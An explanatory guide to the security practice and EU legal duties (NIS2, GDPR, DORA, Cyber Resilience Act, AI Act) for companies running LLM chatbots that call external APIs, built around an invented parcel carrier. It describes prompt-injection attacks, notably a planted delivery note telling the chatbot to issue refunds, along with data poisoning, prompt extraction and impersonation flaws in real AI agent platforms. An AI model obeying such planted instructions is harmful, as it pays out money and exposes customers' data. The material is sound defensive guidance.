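# Security obligations for organisations running LLM applications that call external APIs

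## How does an LLM application that calls external APIs work, and where can it fail?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text, one fragment at a time, well enough to answer questions and follow instructions. Most organisations that use an LLM rely on one hosted by another company, the model provider. They run a smaller program, an LLM application, which sends text to the provider over the internet and uses the text it returns. The two programs communicate through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program asks another for data or for an action. The organisation that runs the application for its staff or customers is the deployer, a term the EU's AI Act defines more narrowly.

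Early LLM applications mostly produced text for people to read, but many now also take actions. The application gives the model a list of functions, such as looking up an order or paying out a refund, and runs the ones the model requests, often through other companies' APIs. A mistake or an attack can therefore cost money or expose customers' records. EU law requires some precautions against this, contracts require others, and many are only good practice.

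In this example, a parcel carrier with 300 staff and a yearly turnover of EUR 60 million has a chatbot on its website that looks up orders and issues refunds. A software firm with 60 staff and a yearly turnover of EUR 8 million supplies the chatbot as a cloud service, runs the servers and holds the account with the model provider. Both companies are invented, but their sizes matter because how EU cybersecurity law applies depends partly on company size. The carrier is the deployer because the chatbot serves its customers and the refunds come out of its bank account.

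### One request, step by step

A customer wants a refund for a parcel that arrived crushed. She logs in to the carrier's website with a password. The carrier's login service checks the password and gives her browser an access token, a credential, usually short-lived, that lets its holder call a service within stated limits. Hers might last an hour and cover only her own orders. The browser attaches the token to each chat message, so the password goes no further than the login service. No data has left the carrier yet, and the only cost is that of running its website as usual.

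Her message, customer number and access token go to the software firm's application server. This is the first time data leave the carrier. The server checks that the carrier's login service issued the token and that it has not expired, then checks which customer it belongs to. The carrier pays for this step through its chatbot subscription.

Next the server assembles the prompt. The customer typed a dozen words, but the model will receive several pages of text, called the context. The developers' standing instructions (the system prompt) come first. The server adds passages from the carrier's refund policy, a description of each available function, and the conversation so far. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the server usually has to send everything again. Assembling the context requires no credential, sends nothing out and costs almost nothing. It is also the software firm's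 last chance to remove personal data that the model does not need.

The server then sends the whole context, including any personal data in it, outside the software firm to the model provider. With it goes an API key, a long-lived secret string that identifies and authorises a calling program and usually determines which account is billed. This key identifies the software firm but carries no information about the customer, and anyone who copies it can use it. Firms with several applications often put an AI gateway between them and the provider. The gateway is a server that holds the provider keys, routes requests and can enforce limits, so the individual applications never handle the keys. The provider bills the firm for both the text it receives and the text it returns, measured in model tokens, which are units of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. Model tokens are unrelated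 to access tokens, although engineers call both "tokens".

The model first returns a tool call, which is a request, in an agreed format, to run a named function with stated arguments, in this case to look up an order by its number. The model can only write text, so it cannot open a network connection itself. The tool call needs no credential and sends no data anywhere new, and the software firm pays only for the few model tokens it contains. The application reads the request and either carries it out or rejects it. Every effect the model has on the outside world depends on that step, which is ordinary software that the firm can write to behave the same way every time.

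To carry out the request, the application calls the carrier's order system through its API. It can pass on an access token tied to this customer, in which case the order system returns only her orders. Or it can use one service credential for all conversations, with the right to read every order the carrier has. That is simpler to build, but then only the application's own code prevents one customer from seeing another's address. The application sends the order number and receives the full record. The server then adds the record to the context and calls the model provider again, so the provider receives the customer's home address even though she never typed it.

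The model now writes a second tool call, for a refund of EUR 40. The application uses the carrier's API key to send the payment reference and the amount to the carrier's payment company. The carrier pays the refund and any fee.

A third call to the model provider produces the reply, which confirms the refund. The server sends it to the customer's browser in the session that her access token opened, and the software firm pays for the model tokens. The final step is a log entry that records the time, the customer number, the messages, the tool calls with their arguments and results, and the number of model tokens. If the firm keeps its logs with an outside service, it needs another API key and has another bill to pay, and an additional company holds the customer's address.

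The software firm, whose turnover is less than a seventh of the carrier's, therefore pays for needless model calls, while the carrier pays for wrong refunds. A contract can shift either loss, but otherwise each company has more reason than the other to guard against the failure it pays for.

### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is text in a user message, document or web page that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It ranks first in the list of risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) published on 3 August 2026. Eric (2026) explains in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that the system prompt, the user's words and any retrieved documents reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, all of the same type. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a form field. Programmers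 solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database cannot run data as a command. Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the certificate company Sectigo, told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent, so every defence lowers the probability of an attack without bringing it to zero. Steve Wilson, the founder of the OWASP list, said in the same ReversingLabs article that prompt injection had at first seemed like SQL injection, a problem careful developers could largely avoid, but that he now regards it as unavoidable.

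An attacker can manipulate the chatbot without taking part in the chat. Suppose the carrier lets senders attach a delivery note to a parcel, and someone writes in the note that the assistant must refund the sender's last ten orders in full. When the chatbot next fetches that record, the note enters the context alongside the firm's own instructions. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) quotes a case of this kind from the OWASP document, in which an attacker plants text in a channel that the system trusts, such as a support ticket, and the model then uses its higher privileges to do things the attacker could not do directly. A planted note can affect only one customer's orders if the application accesses the order system with that customer's access token, but it can affect every customer's orders if the application uses the service credential.

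### The OWASP ranking

The *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* is guidance from OWASP, a non-profit foundation. It is not binding by itself, but it becomes an obligation when a contract refers to it. The contract should name the edition, because Eric found that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the rankings for both years. The last column gives an example of each risk for the carrier's chatbot.

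| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | How it could look in the carrier's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A delivery note contains instructions to pay refunds |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply includes another customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The refund function accepts any order and any amount |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A software package inside the chatbot contains malicious code |
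| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampered training examples make the model approve certain refunds |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A script sends questions all night at the software firm's expense |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The model invents a 90-day refund period and a customer relies on it |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | A customer extracts the rule that refunds under EUR 50 need no approval |
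| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The index that finds documents by meaning returns another client's files |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The chat window runs code that the model's reply contains |

The risk was renamed "hidden context exposure" because outsiders can extract more than the system prompt. The context also includes function descriptions and retrieved policy text. OWASP, as quoted by Invicti, advises assuming that outsiders can discover all of it, so the context should not contain API keys.

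The 2026 edition is the first that OWASP based partly on recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to process them. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to categorise. The incidents count for about a quarter of the ranking and a vote among practitioners for the rest, because the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of specialists. They say the incident data can still move an entry by a tier when it differs greatly from the vote.

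Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners rank prompt injection first, although it would not make the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the gap to security teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible but difficult to test, since the same reasoning could explain a low count for almost any risk. The gap may also partly reflect how the risks are categorised. Eric describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final impacts at the centre. A single attack on the carrier could begin as prompt injection, grow through excessive agency and end as a disclosure of customer data, so how often each category appears in the record may depend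 on which stage the original report described.

Misinformation shows the opposite gap, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. According to Invicti, this is the widest gap on the list. A wrong answer does more damage once an application acts on it. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the refund period is 90 days, the carrier has an unhappy customer, but it also loses money if the chatbot pays the refund.

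A deployer cannot use the incident figures to estimate its own probability of an incident, because nobody counted the applications that ran without trouble. The figures also cover some failures better than others, since vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that someone can name and patch. A badly configured chatbot that pays out wrong refunds seldom becomes an entry, and the company that runs it has little reason to publicise the failure. The 1,075 incidents that the project could not classify may also differ from the rest.

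The vote has its own biases. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, points out that Wilson, who co-led the project, is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. The project also takes sponsorship from the industry, and the new sponsors that OWASP (2026) announced in September included F5 and WitnessAI. The list is still a good inventory of ways to fail, but its order is weaker evidence, and a risk can drop in the order without shrinking. Improper output handling dropped five places in the same year that OWASP widened its scope. The security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that it dropped because everything above it had become more urgent.

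### Too much power, too little limit

The rise of excessive agency from sixth to third is better supported than most of the ranking, because the vote and the record agree closely on it. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* attributes the problem mainly to the broad, poorly controlled scope of the model's actions, rather than to its ability to act. Infosecurity Magazine lists three main causes from OWASP's entry: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Developers could easily build all three into the carrier's chatbot. They might install a general payment connector that can also delete payment records, when the chatbot only needs to issue refunds. They might also give it the service credential that reads every order, or let it pay any amount without asking a member of staff. Any of these can cause harm without an attacker, since an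 ambiguous message from an honest customer can also trigger the wrong tool call.

The main change between the editions was in how organisations use the models. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces when OWASP first drew up the list. By 2026 the norm was agents, which have lasting memory and access to files and APIs, and carry out tasks in several steps. NTTデータ先端技術 observes that OWASP added little to the text of the entry, and interprets the entry's rise as a known weakness now appearing in practice.

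Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, is sceptical of the ranking. He argues in the ReversingLabs article that a system needs enough agency to repair its own security gaps, and that limiting its agency makes it less capable and less secure. That may be right for an AI system that maintains software, but the argument is weak for a refund chatbot, which has nothing to repair and needs only two functions.

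Unbounded consumption rose the most, from tenth to sixth. The term covers applications that let users trigger model calls without adequate limits. Earlier editions treated it chiefly as a way to take a service offline. Invicti explains that the 2026 entry focuses on attackers who spend almost nothing to trigger computation that is expensive for someone else. Security specialists call the result "denial of wallet". Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can become dozens or hundreds of operations, and an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a budget with no attacker involved.

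The bill also grows faster than the number of calls, because the server sends the whole context again each time. Suppose the first call to the model provider sends 3,000 model tokens, and each tool call with its result adds 500. Then *n* calls send

3,000*n* + 250*n*(*n* − 1)

model tokens in total. The crushed parcel took three calls, which comes to 10,500. If the refund function keeps returning an error and the model keeps trying until the fiftieth call, the total is 762,500, about 73 times as much text for about 17 times as many calls. Some providers give discounts on repeated text, which softens the effect without removing it. In both cases the customer sent one message, so a limit on messages per minute would not have stopped the loop.

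## Which EU laws bind the organisation that runs one?

The EU has no separate security law for LLM applications. The carrier and the software firm come under general laws instead, and whether each law applies depends on a different factor: the company's sector, its size, the data it handles, the software it sells, or the kind of decision it lets a machine influence. A company can be exempt from one law and still be bound by another, so it has to go through all six questions.

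| Question | Law that applies if yes | Carrier | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the application process personal data? | GDPR, Article 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Is the organisation a bank, insurer, payment institution or other financial entity? | DORA, in place of the matching NIS2 rules | No | No |
| Is it of a type listed in NIS2, and at least medium-sized? | NIS2, through national law | Yes, as a courier | Probably, as a cloud service provider |
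| Is it also one of the digital or ICT providers listed in the Implementing Regulation? | Implementing Regulation | No | Probably |
| Does it put software or devices on the market under its own name? | Cyber Resilience Act | Only if it publishes an app | Doubtful for a service that runs in a browser |
| Does the application serve a high-risk purpose under the AI Act? | AI Act, Articles 15 and 26 | No | No |

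NIS2 needs the longest explanation, because the answer depends on the organisation's sector, size and country.

### Sector and size under NIS2

NIS2 is Directive (EU) 2022/2555, the EU's general cybersecurity law. It lists 18 sectors in two annexes. Annex I has 11 "sectors of high criticality", including energy, transport, banking, health and digital infrastructure. Annex II has seven more, including postal and courier services, food, chemicals and some kinds of manufacturing.

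Within each sector, the annexes list specific types of organisation, often a narrower group than the sector's title suggests. Under road transport, for instance, Annex I lists only road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, so it does not include ordinary hauliers. Neither annex lists hotel chains, law firms or advertising agencies, however many people they employ.

Using AI does not affect whether an organisation is in scope. Once it is in scope, though, Article 21 requires it to protect the network and information systems it uses for its operations or services. These include a customer chatbot, even if the organisation is in scope for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

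For size, NIS2 borrows the EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises from a Commission recommendation of 2003. An organisation of a listed type is in scope if it is at least medium-sized, which means

staff ≥ 50, or (turnover > EUR 10 million and balance sheet > EUR 10 million).

A firm meets the financial test only if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed their thresholds, so one with 30 staff, a turnover of EUR 15 million and a balance sheet of EUR 4 million is still small. The carrier, with 300 staff, is well above the staff threshold. The software firm's turnover of EUR 8 million is too low, but its 60 staff are enough on their own.

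Some organisations are in scope at any size, including telecoms providers, domain name registries and central government bodies. A small organisation of a listed type is also in scope if it is the only provider in its country of an essential service, or if disruption to its service could seriously affect public safety, security or health.

### Essential and important entities

NIS2 divides the organisations in scope into essential and important entities. An organisation is essential if it is a type listed in Annex I and exceeds the ceilings for medium-sized enterprises, which means it has at least 250 staff, or both a turnover above EUR 50 million and a balance sheet above EUR 43 million. Some types are essential at any size, and a Member State can designate others as essential. All other organisations in scope are important entities.

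The carrier is large enough to be essential, but couriers are in Annex II, so it is an important entity. Cloud service providers are in Annex I, but the software firm is only medium-sized, so it would also be an important entity.

Both classes owe the same security measures and the same incident reports. They differ in supervision and penalties.

| | Essential entities | Important entities |
|---|---|---|
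| When authorities check | At any time, including random checks and regular audits | After evidence or a tip suggests a breach |
| Maximum fine that national law must allow, at least | EUR 10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | EUR 7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Temporary ban on the chief executive | Possible as a last resort | Not provided for in NIS2 |

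In both classes, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum only when turnover is above EUR 500 million. For the carrier, 1.4% of turnover is EUR 840,000, so its ceiling is EUR 7 million, nearly 12% of its annual turnover. The software firm has the same ceiling, which is 87.5% of its annual turnover. An authority is unlikely to impose a fine close to that ceiling, since fines must be proportionate and the authority must consider the damage, the duration of the breach and how far the company cooperated. These fines cover failures in security measures and incident reporting. Each country sets its own penalties for other breaches, such as failing to register.

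Article 20 also requires the management body to approve the security measures, oversee how the organisation carries them out, and take training. National law must make it possible to hold the management body liable when the organisation breaches Article 21. Under Recital 128, NIS2 does not oblige countries to make managers liable for damage to third parties, so national law determines whether a director of the carrier could owe a customer compensation. The carrier's board must approve the measures under which the chatbot runs, such as who may raise its refund limit, but does not have to read the system prompt. Buying the chatbot as a service does not transfer the board's duty to the software firm.

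### The national law behind the directive

NIS2 is a directive, so it is addressed to the Member States, which then pass the laws that bind companies. "NIS2 requires" is therefore shorthand for what a national law requires, and Article 5 lets that law be stricter than the directive. The carrier answers to the country where it is established. A cloud service provider answers to the country where it mainly makes its cybersecurity decisions, so the carrier and the software firm may have different authorities and somewhat different rules. A cloud provider based outside the EU that offers services in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the Member States it serves.

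Countries had until 17 October 2024 to pass these laws, and most were late. The European Commission sent letters of formal notice to 23 of the 27. CADE's *European Commission takes four countries to EU court over NIS2 delays* dates those letters to 28 November 2024 and the next round of warnings to 7 May 2025. In 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Reuters' *EU sues Ireland, Spain, France, Netherlands over cybersecurity regulation failings*. The Commission is asking for a lump sum, plus daily penalties until each country reports that its law is complete.

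The Dutch law took effect on 15 August 2026 and covers about 8,000 organisations, according to Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*. Four days later, *Helft NIS2-organisaties mist deadline* (Monterie, 2026) reported that more than half of them had not yet registered. Some were probably just slow, but others may not have known the law applied to them. The Irish minister responsible expected to report a finished law by the end of 2026. The Record found no comparable statement from Spain, France or the Netherlands when it covered the court case.

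Under the settled case law of the Court of Justice, a state that has not yet turned a directive into national law cannot enforce it against a private company. A courier in such a country may therefore have no enforceable NIS2 duties yet, although the GDPR applies to it in full. It would be unwise to build a chatbot on the assumption that NIS2 won't apply, since the chatbot will probably still be in use when the national law takes effect.

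### Who the Implementing Regulation binds

Article 21 describes the security measures in general terms. For some organisations the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) spells them out in detail, and it also defines more closely when an incident is serious enough to report. It binds only the types of provider named in its title:

- cloud computing, data centre and content delivery network providers
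- managed service providers and managed security service providers
- online marketplaces, search engines and social networks
- domain name system providers, top-level domain registries and trust service providers

Couriers are not on the list, so the carrier has to meet the general terms of Article 21 as its national law states them. Using the Implementing Regulation as a checklist is good practice but not a legal duty.

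The software firm is on the list if its chatbot is a cloud computing service. NIS2 defines this as a digital service that gives on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources. Recital 33 includes software as a service, and a chatbot that many clients rent on the same servers fits the description well. However, the recital describes on-demand administration as the client's ability to obtain capacity without any human involvement from the provider. If the firm's engineers set up every client by hand and decide how much capacity each one gets, the firm could argue that its chatbot isn't a cloud computing service. Relying on that argument would be a considerable risk for a small firm, because the recital explicitly names software as a service.

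A software firm of 60 people therefore faces more detailed rules than a courier five times its size. This makes some sense, since a break-in at the software firm could expose the customers of every company that rents the chatbot. The Implementing Regulation lets a firm too small to meet a requirement take other measures that achieve the same purpose, and some requirements apply only where appropriate or feasible. If the firm leaves a requirement out, it must record why. This is extra work for the software firm, because NIS2 itself does not require important entities to document their compliance systematically.

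This regulation fills in the details of a duty that national law has to create, and the power to inspect and fine also comes from national law. So although a regulation, unlike a directive, applies directly in every Member State, there may be detailed EU rules for the software firm before an Irish authority can enforce them, if the firm takes its security decisions in Dublin.

### What would change the result

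Small changes in the facts can move either company into another category. The 2003 recommendation counts staff in full-time equivalents, so if 25 of the software firm's 60 people work half-time, it has 47.5 staff. With a turnover of EUR 8 million, it is then a small enterprise outside NIS2. Under the same recommendation, a company that crosses a threshold changes category only if it stays across it for two consecutive accounting years.

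A change of ownership can make the software firm an essential entity even if it hires no one. If a group with 5,000 employees buys most of the firm's shares, the group's staff and turnover count towards the firm's size, which would then exceed the ceilings for medium-sized enterprises. NIS2 allows Member States to consider how independent a subsidiary's systems are from the rest of its group, so the firm's classification can differ between countries.

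Which law applies also depends on how the firm supplies the chatbot. If the carrier runs the software on its own servers, the firm is no longer providing a cloud service, but it is still on the list as a managed service provider if its engineers operate or maintain the software for the carrier, on site or remotely. That definition has no exception for services within a group, so a courier group that moves its IT staff into a separate company should check whether the new company falls under it. If the firm only sells a licence, it probably falls under the Cyber Resilience Act but not NIS2.

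Whether NIS2 covers the carrier depends mainly on what it carries. Recital 12, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), includes couriers that perform at least one step in the postal delivery chain, such as collecting, sorting, transporting or distributing postal items, but excludes transport unconnected with those steps. A company that only moves pallets between factories could have 300 staff and the same chatbot and still be outside NIS2. A parcel carrier that also ran an online marketplace would be on the Implementing Regulation's list. Building the chatbot in-house would not put the carrier on that list, but renting it out to other couriers could.

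### The GDPR and DORA

Article 32 of the GDPR applies to any organisation within the regulation's reach that processes personal data, whatever its sector or size. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and passing it on counts as processing. The carrier's chatbot handles names, addresses and complaints, so the article applies from the first conversation. It also applies to an internal assistant that summarises staff emails.

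Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It binds both the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the example, the carrier is the controller and the software firm is its processor. The model provider is normally another processor, but if it uses the conversations for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use. The maximum fine for breaching Article 32 is EUR 10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

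A single leak can put the carrier in breach of both the GDPR and NIS2. For example, an attacker might use the chatbot's service credential to read every customer's address, and the investigation might find that the carrier had neglected its access controls. If the data protection authority has fined the carrier, Article 35 of NIS2 bars the cybersecurity authority from fining it again for the same conduct. The cybersecurity authority may still order the carrier to repair its systems.

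DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, is the financial sector's equivalent of NIS2 and has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers, investment firms and payment institutions follow DORA's rules on ICT risk, incident reporting and suppliers instead of the corresponding NIS2 rules, and financial supervisors enforce DORA's rules. Under Recital 28 of NIS2, Member States should not apply both sets of duties to the same financial entity. DORA therefore covers the carrier's payment company but not the carrier itself, even though the carrier's chatbot pays out money. The software firm would also remain under NIS2 if it sold a chatbot to a bank, because the sale would not make it a financial entity. However, the bank would have to write DORA's requirements into the contract.

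### The Cyber Resilience Act and cloud services

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates makers of "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that can connect to a device or a network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 (European Commission, *EU cybersecurity policies*). Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and serious security incidents since 11 September 2026 (Visser, 2026, *Europese cybermeldplicht treedt vrijdag in werking*). Most of their other duties, including secure design and security updates, start on 11 December 2027.

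It is unclear how far the Act covers cloud services. It covers a product's "remote data processing", which is processing on remote servers that the maker designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The servers behind a smart lock therefore count as part of the lock. A service that people use only through a website, with no product attached, is generally outside the Act and left to NIS2. The chatbot on the carrier's website looks like such a service, but its chat window runs some of the software firm's code in the customer's browser, and someone could argue that this code is a product.

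The case is clearer when there is an app. If the software firm supplies a component that clients build into their own mobile apps, the component is a product, and the firm's servers probably fall under the Act with it. If the carrier publishes a parcel-tracking app under its own name, the carrier is the maker, even if another company wrote the code and the app is free. The chatbot's servers probably count as part of the carrier's app if the chatbot was built to the carrier's order, but probably not if the carrier has a standard subscription, because the test is who is responsible for the servers' design.

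### Provider or deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act's security duties depend on what an organisation uses the system for. They apply to high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products such as machinery and medical devices (Annex I of the Act) and systems for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Annex III does not list looking up parcels or paying refunds. The carrier could still fall under Annex III if it used the same model for another task, such as assigning routes to drivers based on their individual behaviour.

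Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against people who try to manipulate a system's training data or inputs. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months, among other duties.

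Under the Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A company that calls someone else's model over an API does not become that model's provider, but the application it builds around the model is a separate AI system with its own provider. The software firm is therefore the provider of the chatbot it sells, and the carrier is the deployer.

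If the carrier's own developers had built the chatbot on the model API, the carrier would be both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes doing so for one's own use. The same would probably be true if it had commissioned the chatbot from an agency and launched it under its own brand. A company that subscribes to a finished assistant and writes a few instructions for it is normally a deployer. It can still become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use. A personnel department that sets up a general chat assistant to rank job applicants may therefore take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15, even if it wrote no code.

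The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, but older guides still give the original dates. Providers and deployers that breach them can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two figures, whereas NIS2 uses the higher one for everyone. If the software firm sold a high-risk system, its maximum fine under the AI Act would be EUR 240,000, compared with EUR 7 million under NIS2.

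### The proposal to amend NIS2

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to NIS2. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would add a size class, the small mid-cap. These are companies too large to count as medium-sized, with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most EUR 150 million or a balance sheet of at most EUR 129 million. As a rule, small mid-caps in Annex I sectors would be important entities instead of essential ones. A cloud provider with 400 staff and a turnover of EUR 90 million, for example, would no longer face routine audits, and the minimum ceiling for its fines would drop from EUR 10 million to EUR 7 million. The carrier and the software firm are already important entities, so this change would not affect them.

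Another proposed amendment matters more to the software firm. Member States could no longer add their own technical requirements where the Commission has set detailed ones, as it has for cloud providers. An organisation could also obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity as a whole, and authorities could not then impose a targeted security audit on the points the certificate covers. This exemption may save less work than it seems to, because the proposal would also allow Member States to make such certificates compulsory.

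None of this is law yet. The Commission's policy overview still describes the amendments as proposed, and Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, according to the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a position on 21 October on the Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal on data protection and incident reporting. Even if both institutions had adopted the NIS2 amendments in December 2026, countries would have had another year to change their laws. Organisations should plan on the current classes lasting through 2027.

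### Organisations outside NIS2

A supplier outside NIS2 can still face most of its requirements through its customers' contracts. Article 21 requires organisations in scope to manage the security of their supply chain, including their relationships with direct suppliers. For the providers it binds, the Implementing Regulation adds that contracts should contain adequate security clauses, for example one requiring the supplier to take the measures in Article 21. If the software firm had 40 staff, no cybersecurity authority would supervise it under NIS2, but the carrier would still have to ask how it protects the chatbot and would probably put the answers into the contract.

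The duties may then look much the same, but their legal basis differs. The firm owes the carrier only what it agreed to in the contract, and if it fails, the carrier can claim damages or end the contract but cannot fine it. The contract may also be stricter than the law, because a cautious customer can demand things that Article 21 does not. The European Commission acknowledges in its proposal that many organisations in scope send their suppliers long questionnaires, each in a different format. A small firm with 20 regulated clients may therefore have to answer the same question about its API keys in 20 formats. The Commission wants to issue guidelines on how much these organisations should ask of their suppliers.

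The model provider is a direct supplier of the software firm, which holds the account, but not of the carrier. If the software firm is under NIS2, it has its own duty to consider the model provider's security. If it is too small to be covered, nobody in the chain has a direct NIS2 duty to check the model provider, which receives every customer's address, although the carrier's contract could require the software firm to do so.

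## How should users and connected services be authenticated?

When the carrier's chatbot looks up an order, three parties have to prove their identity. The customer signs in to the carrier's login service. The software firm's application presents its own credential to the carrier's order system. The order system identifies itself to the application with its HTTPS certificate. If the application didn't check that certificate, an impostor could collect the application's credentials and send back text that misleads the model.

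Authentication confirms who someone is but not what they may do, which is a matter of authorisation. An authenticated application can still fetch the wrong customer's order, because the order system may identify the application without identifying the user it is acting for.

The EU's NIS2 Directive and GDPR do not prescribe an authentication protocol, though NIS2 lists access control and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication among its security measures. Using a particular technique is therefore a matter of good practice unless a contract requires it.

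### Signing in and staying signed in

A chatbot should get the customer's identity from the login service, never from the conversation. The security company AppOmni found a flaw of this kind in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to automate IT and office work. According to Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, an attacker with no credentials could impersonate an employee in a chat using only that employee's email address. The attacker could then trigger AI agents with the employee's rights, even if the employee was an administrator. ServiceNow has patched the flaw, which scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported no sign that anyone had exploited it.

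Knowing a customer's email address, or the name and parcel number on a shipping label, doesn't prove that a user is that customer, since many other people may know these details. A carrier's chatbot should take the customer number from the verified access token and ignore any customer number the user types.

If the order system can check an access token without asking the login service, the token usually keeps working until it expires, even after the customer has signed out. A lifetime of minutes rather than days limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. Signing out should clear the chat window so that the next person at a shared computer can't read the conversation. When an access token expires in mid-chat, the application should get a new one or ask the customer to sign in again. It should not switch to a service credential to keep the conversation going.

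Short-lived access tokens do not protect an application that lets people in without signing in. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that IBM disclosed in October 2026 in Langflow, an open-source tool for building LLM applications. Automatic login was on by default, so anyone could request a session with full administrator rights. Earlier fixes had made access tokens expire sooner, but an attacker could still request new ones.

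Administrators need stronger sign-in than customers. Someone who can edit the system prompt, raise the refund limit or read the logs can affect every conversation, so a password alone is not enough. Multi-factor authentication adds a second proof of identity, such as a passkey or a hardware security key. Both resist phishing because they work only on the genuine website. Customers shouldn't need a second factor just to track a parcel, but the carrier could reasonably ask for one before it sends a refund to a new bank account.

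### What an anonymous visitor may do

Many public chatbots have no sign-in. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the British government commissioned, gives several examples of chatbots that answer common questions, recommend products and track orders. The first two tasks need no personal data. Whether an anonymous visitor should be able to track an order depends on what the chatbot returns.

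A workable rule is that the chatbot gives anonymous visitors only what the public website would show. For the carrier, that means prices, opening hours, the refund policy and the status of a parcel whose tracking number the visitor enters. The rule excludes the recipient's name and address, because anyone who handles the parcel can read the tracking number printed on it. Refunds and changes of address require sign-in, and the chatbot can link to the login page.

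The credential, and not only the instructions, should limit what the model can do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a shopping assistant that can read a "products" table but cannot read other tables or change anything. Anonymous chats on the carrier's website should likewise use a separate credential that cannot read personal data, so that a visitor who persuades the model to look for such data still cannot get it.

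### The confused deputy

Suppose customer 7731 has signed in and asks about order 58213, which belongs to customer 4402, because she mistyped the order number. The model writes a tool call for that order because she asked about it.

If the application uses the shared service credential, the order system checks only that the credential is genuine and is allowed to read orders. The credential passes both checks, so the system returns the record, including a stranger's name and home address, and the model uses it to answer the user's question. This leak requires no stolen password or prompt injection, and an attacker could cause it on purpose with a script that tries one order number after another.

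The confused deputy problem occurs when a program with broad rights acts for a user who has few, and the action succeeds because of the program's rights. The programmer Norm Hardy described it in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

With a user-bound access token, the same mistake is harmless. The application sends the request with a token that contains the number 7731. The order system sees that order 58213 belongs to 4402 and refuses the request. It should answer "not found", just as it would for an order that doesn't exist, because a different error message would let an attacker work out which order numbers are real.

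### Delegation with OAuth

OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access on someone's behalf without giving it their password. It normally works like this:

1. The application creates a random secret and computes a hash of it, a fingerprint that cannot practically be reversed. It sends the customer's browser to the login service with the hash, the rights it wants and the name of the service it wants to call.
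2. The customer signs in at the login service, which shows her which application is asking and what for. She consents.
3. The login service sends her browser back to the application with a one-time code.
4. The application sends the code and the original secret to the login service, which hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 1. If they match, it issues an access token.
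5. The application attaches the access token to its requests until it expires.

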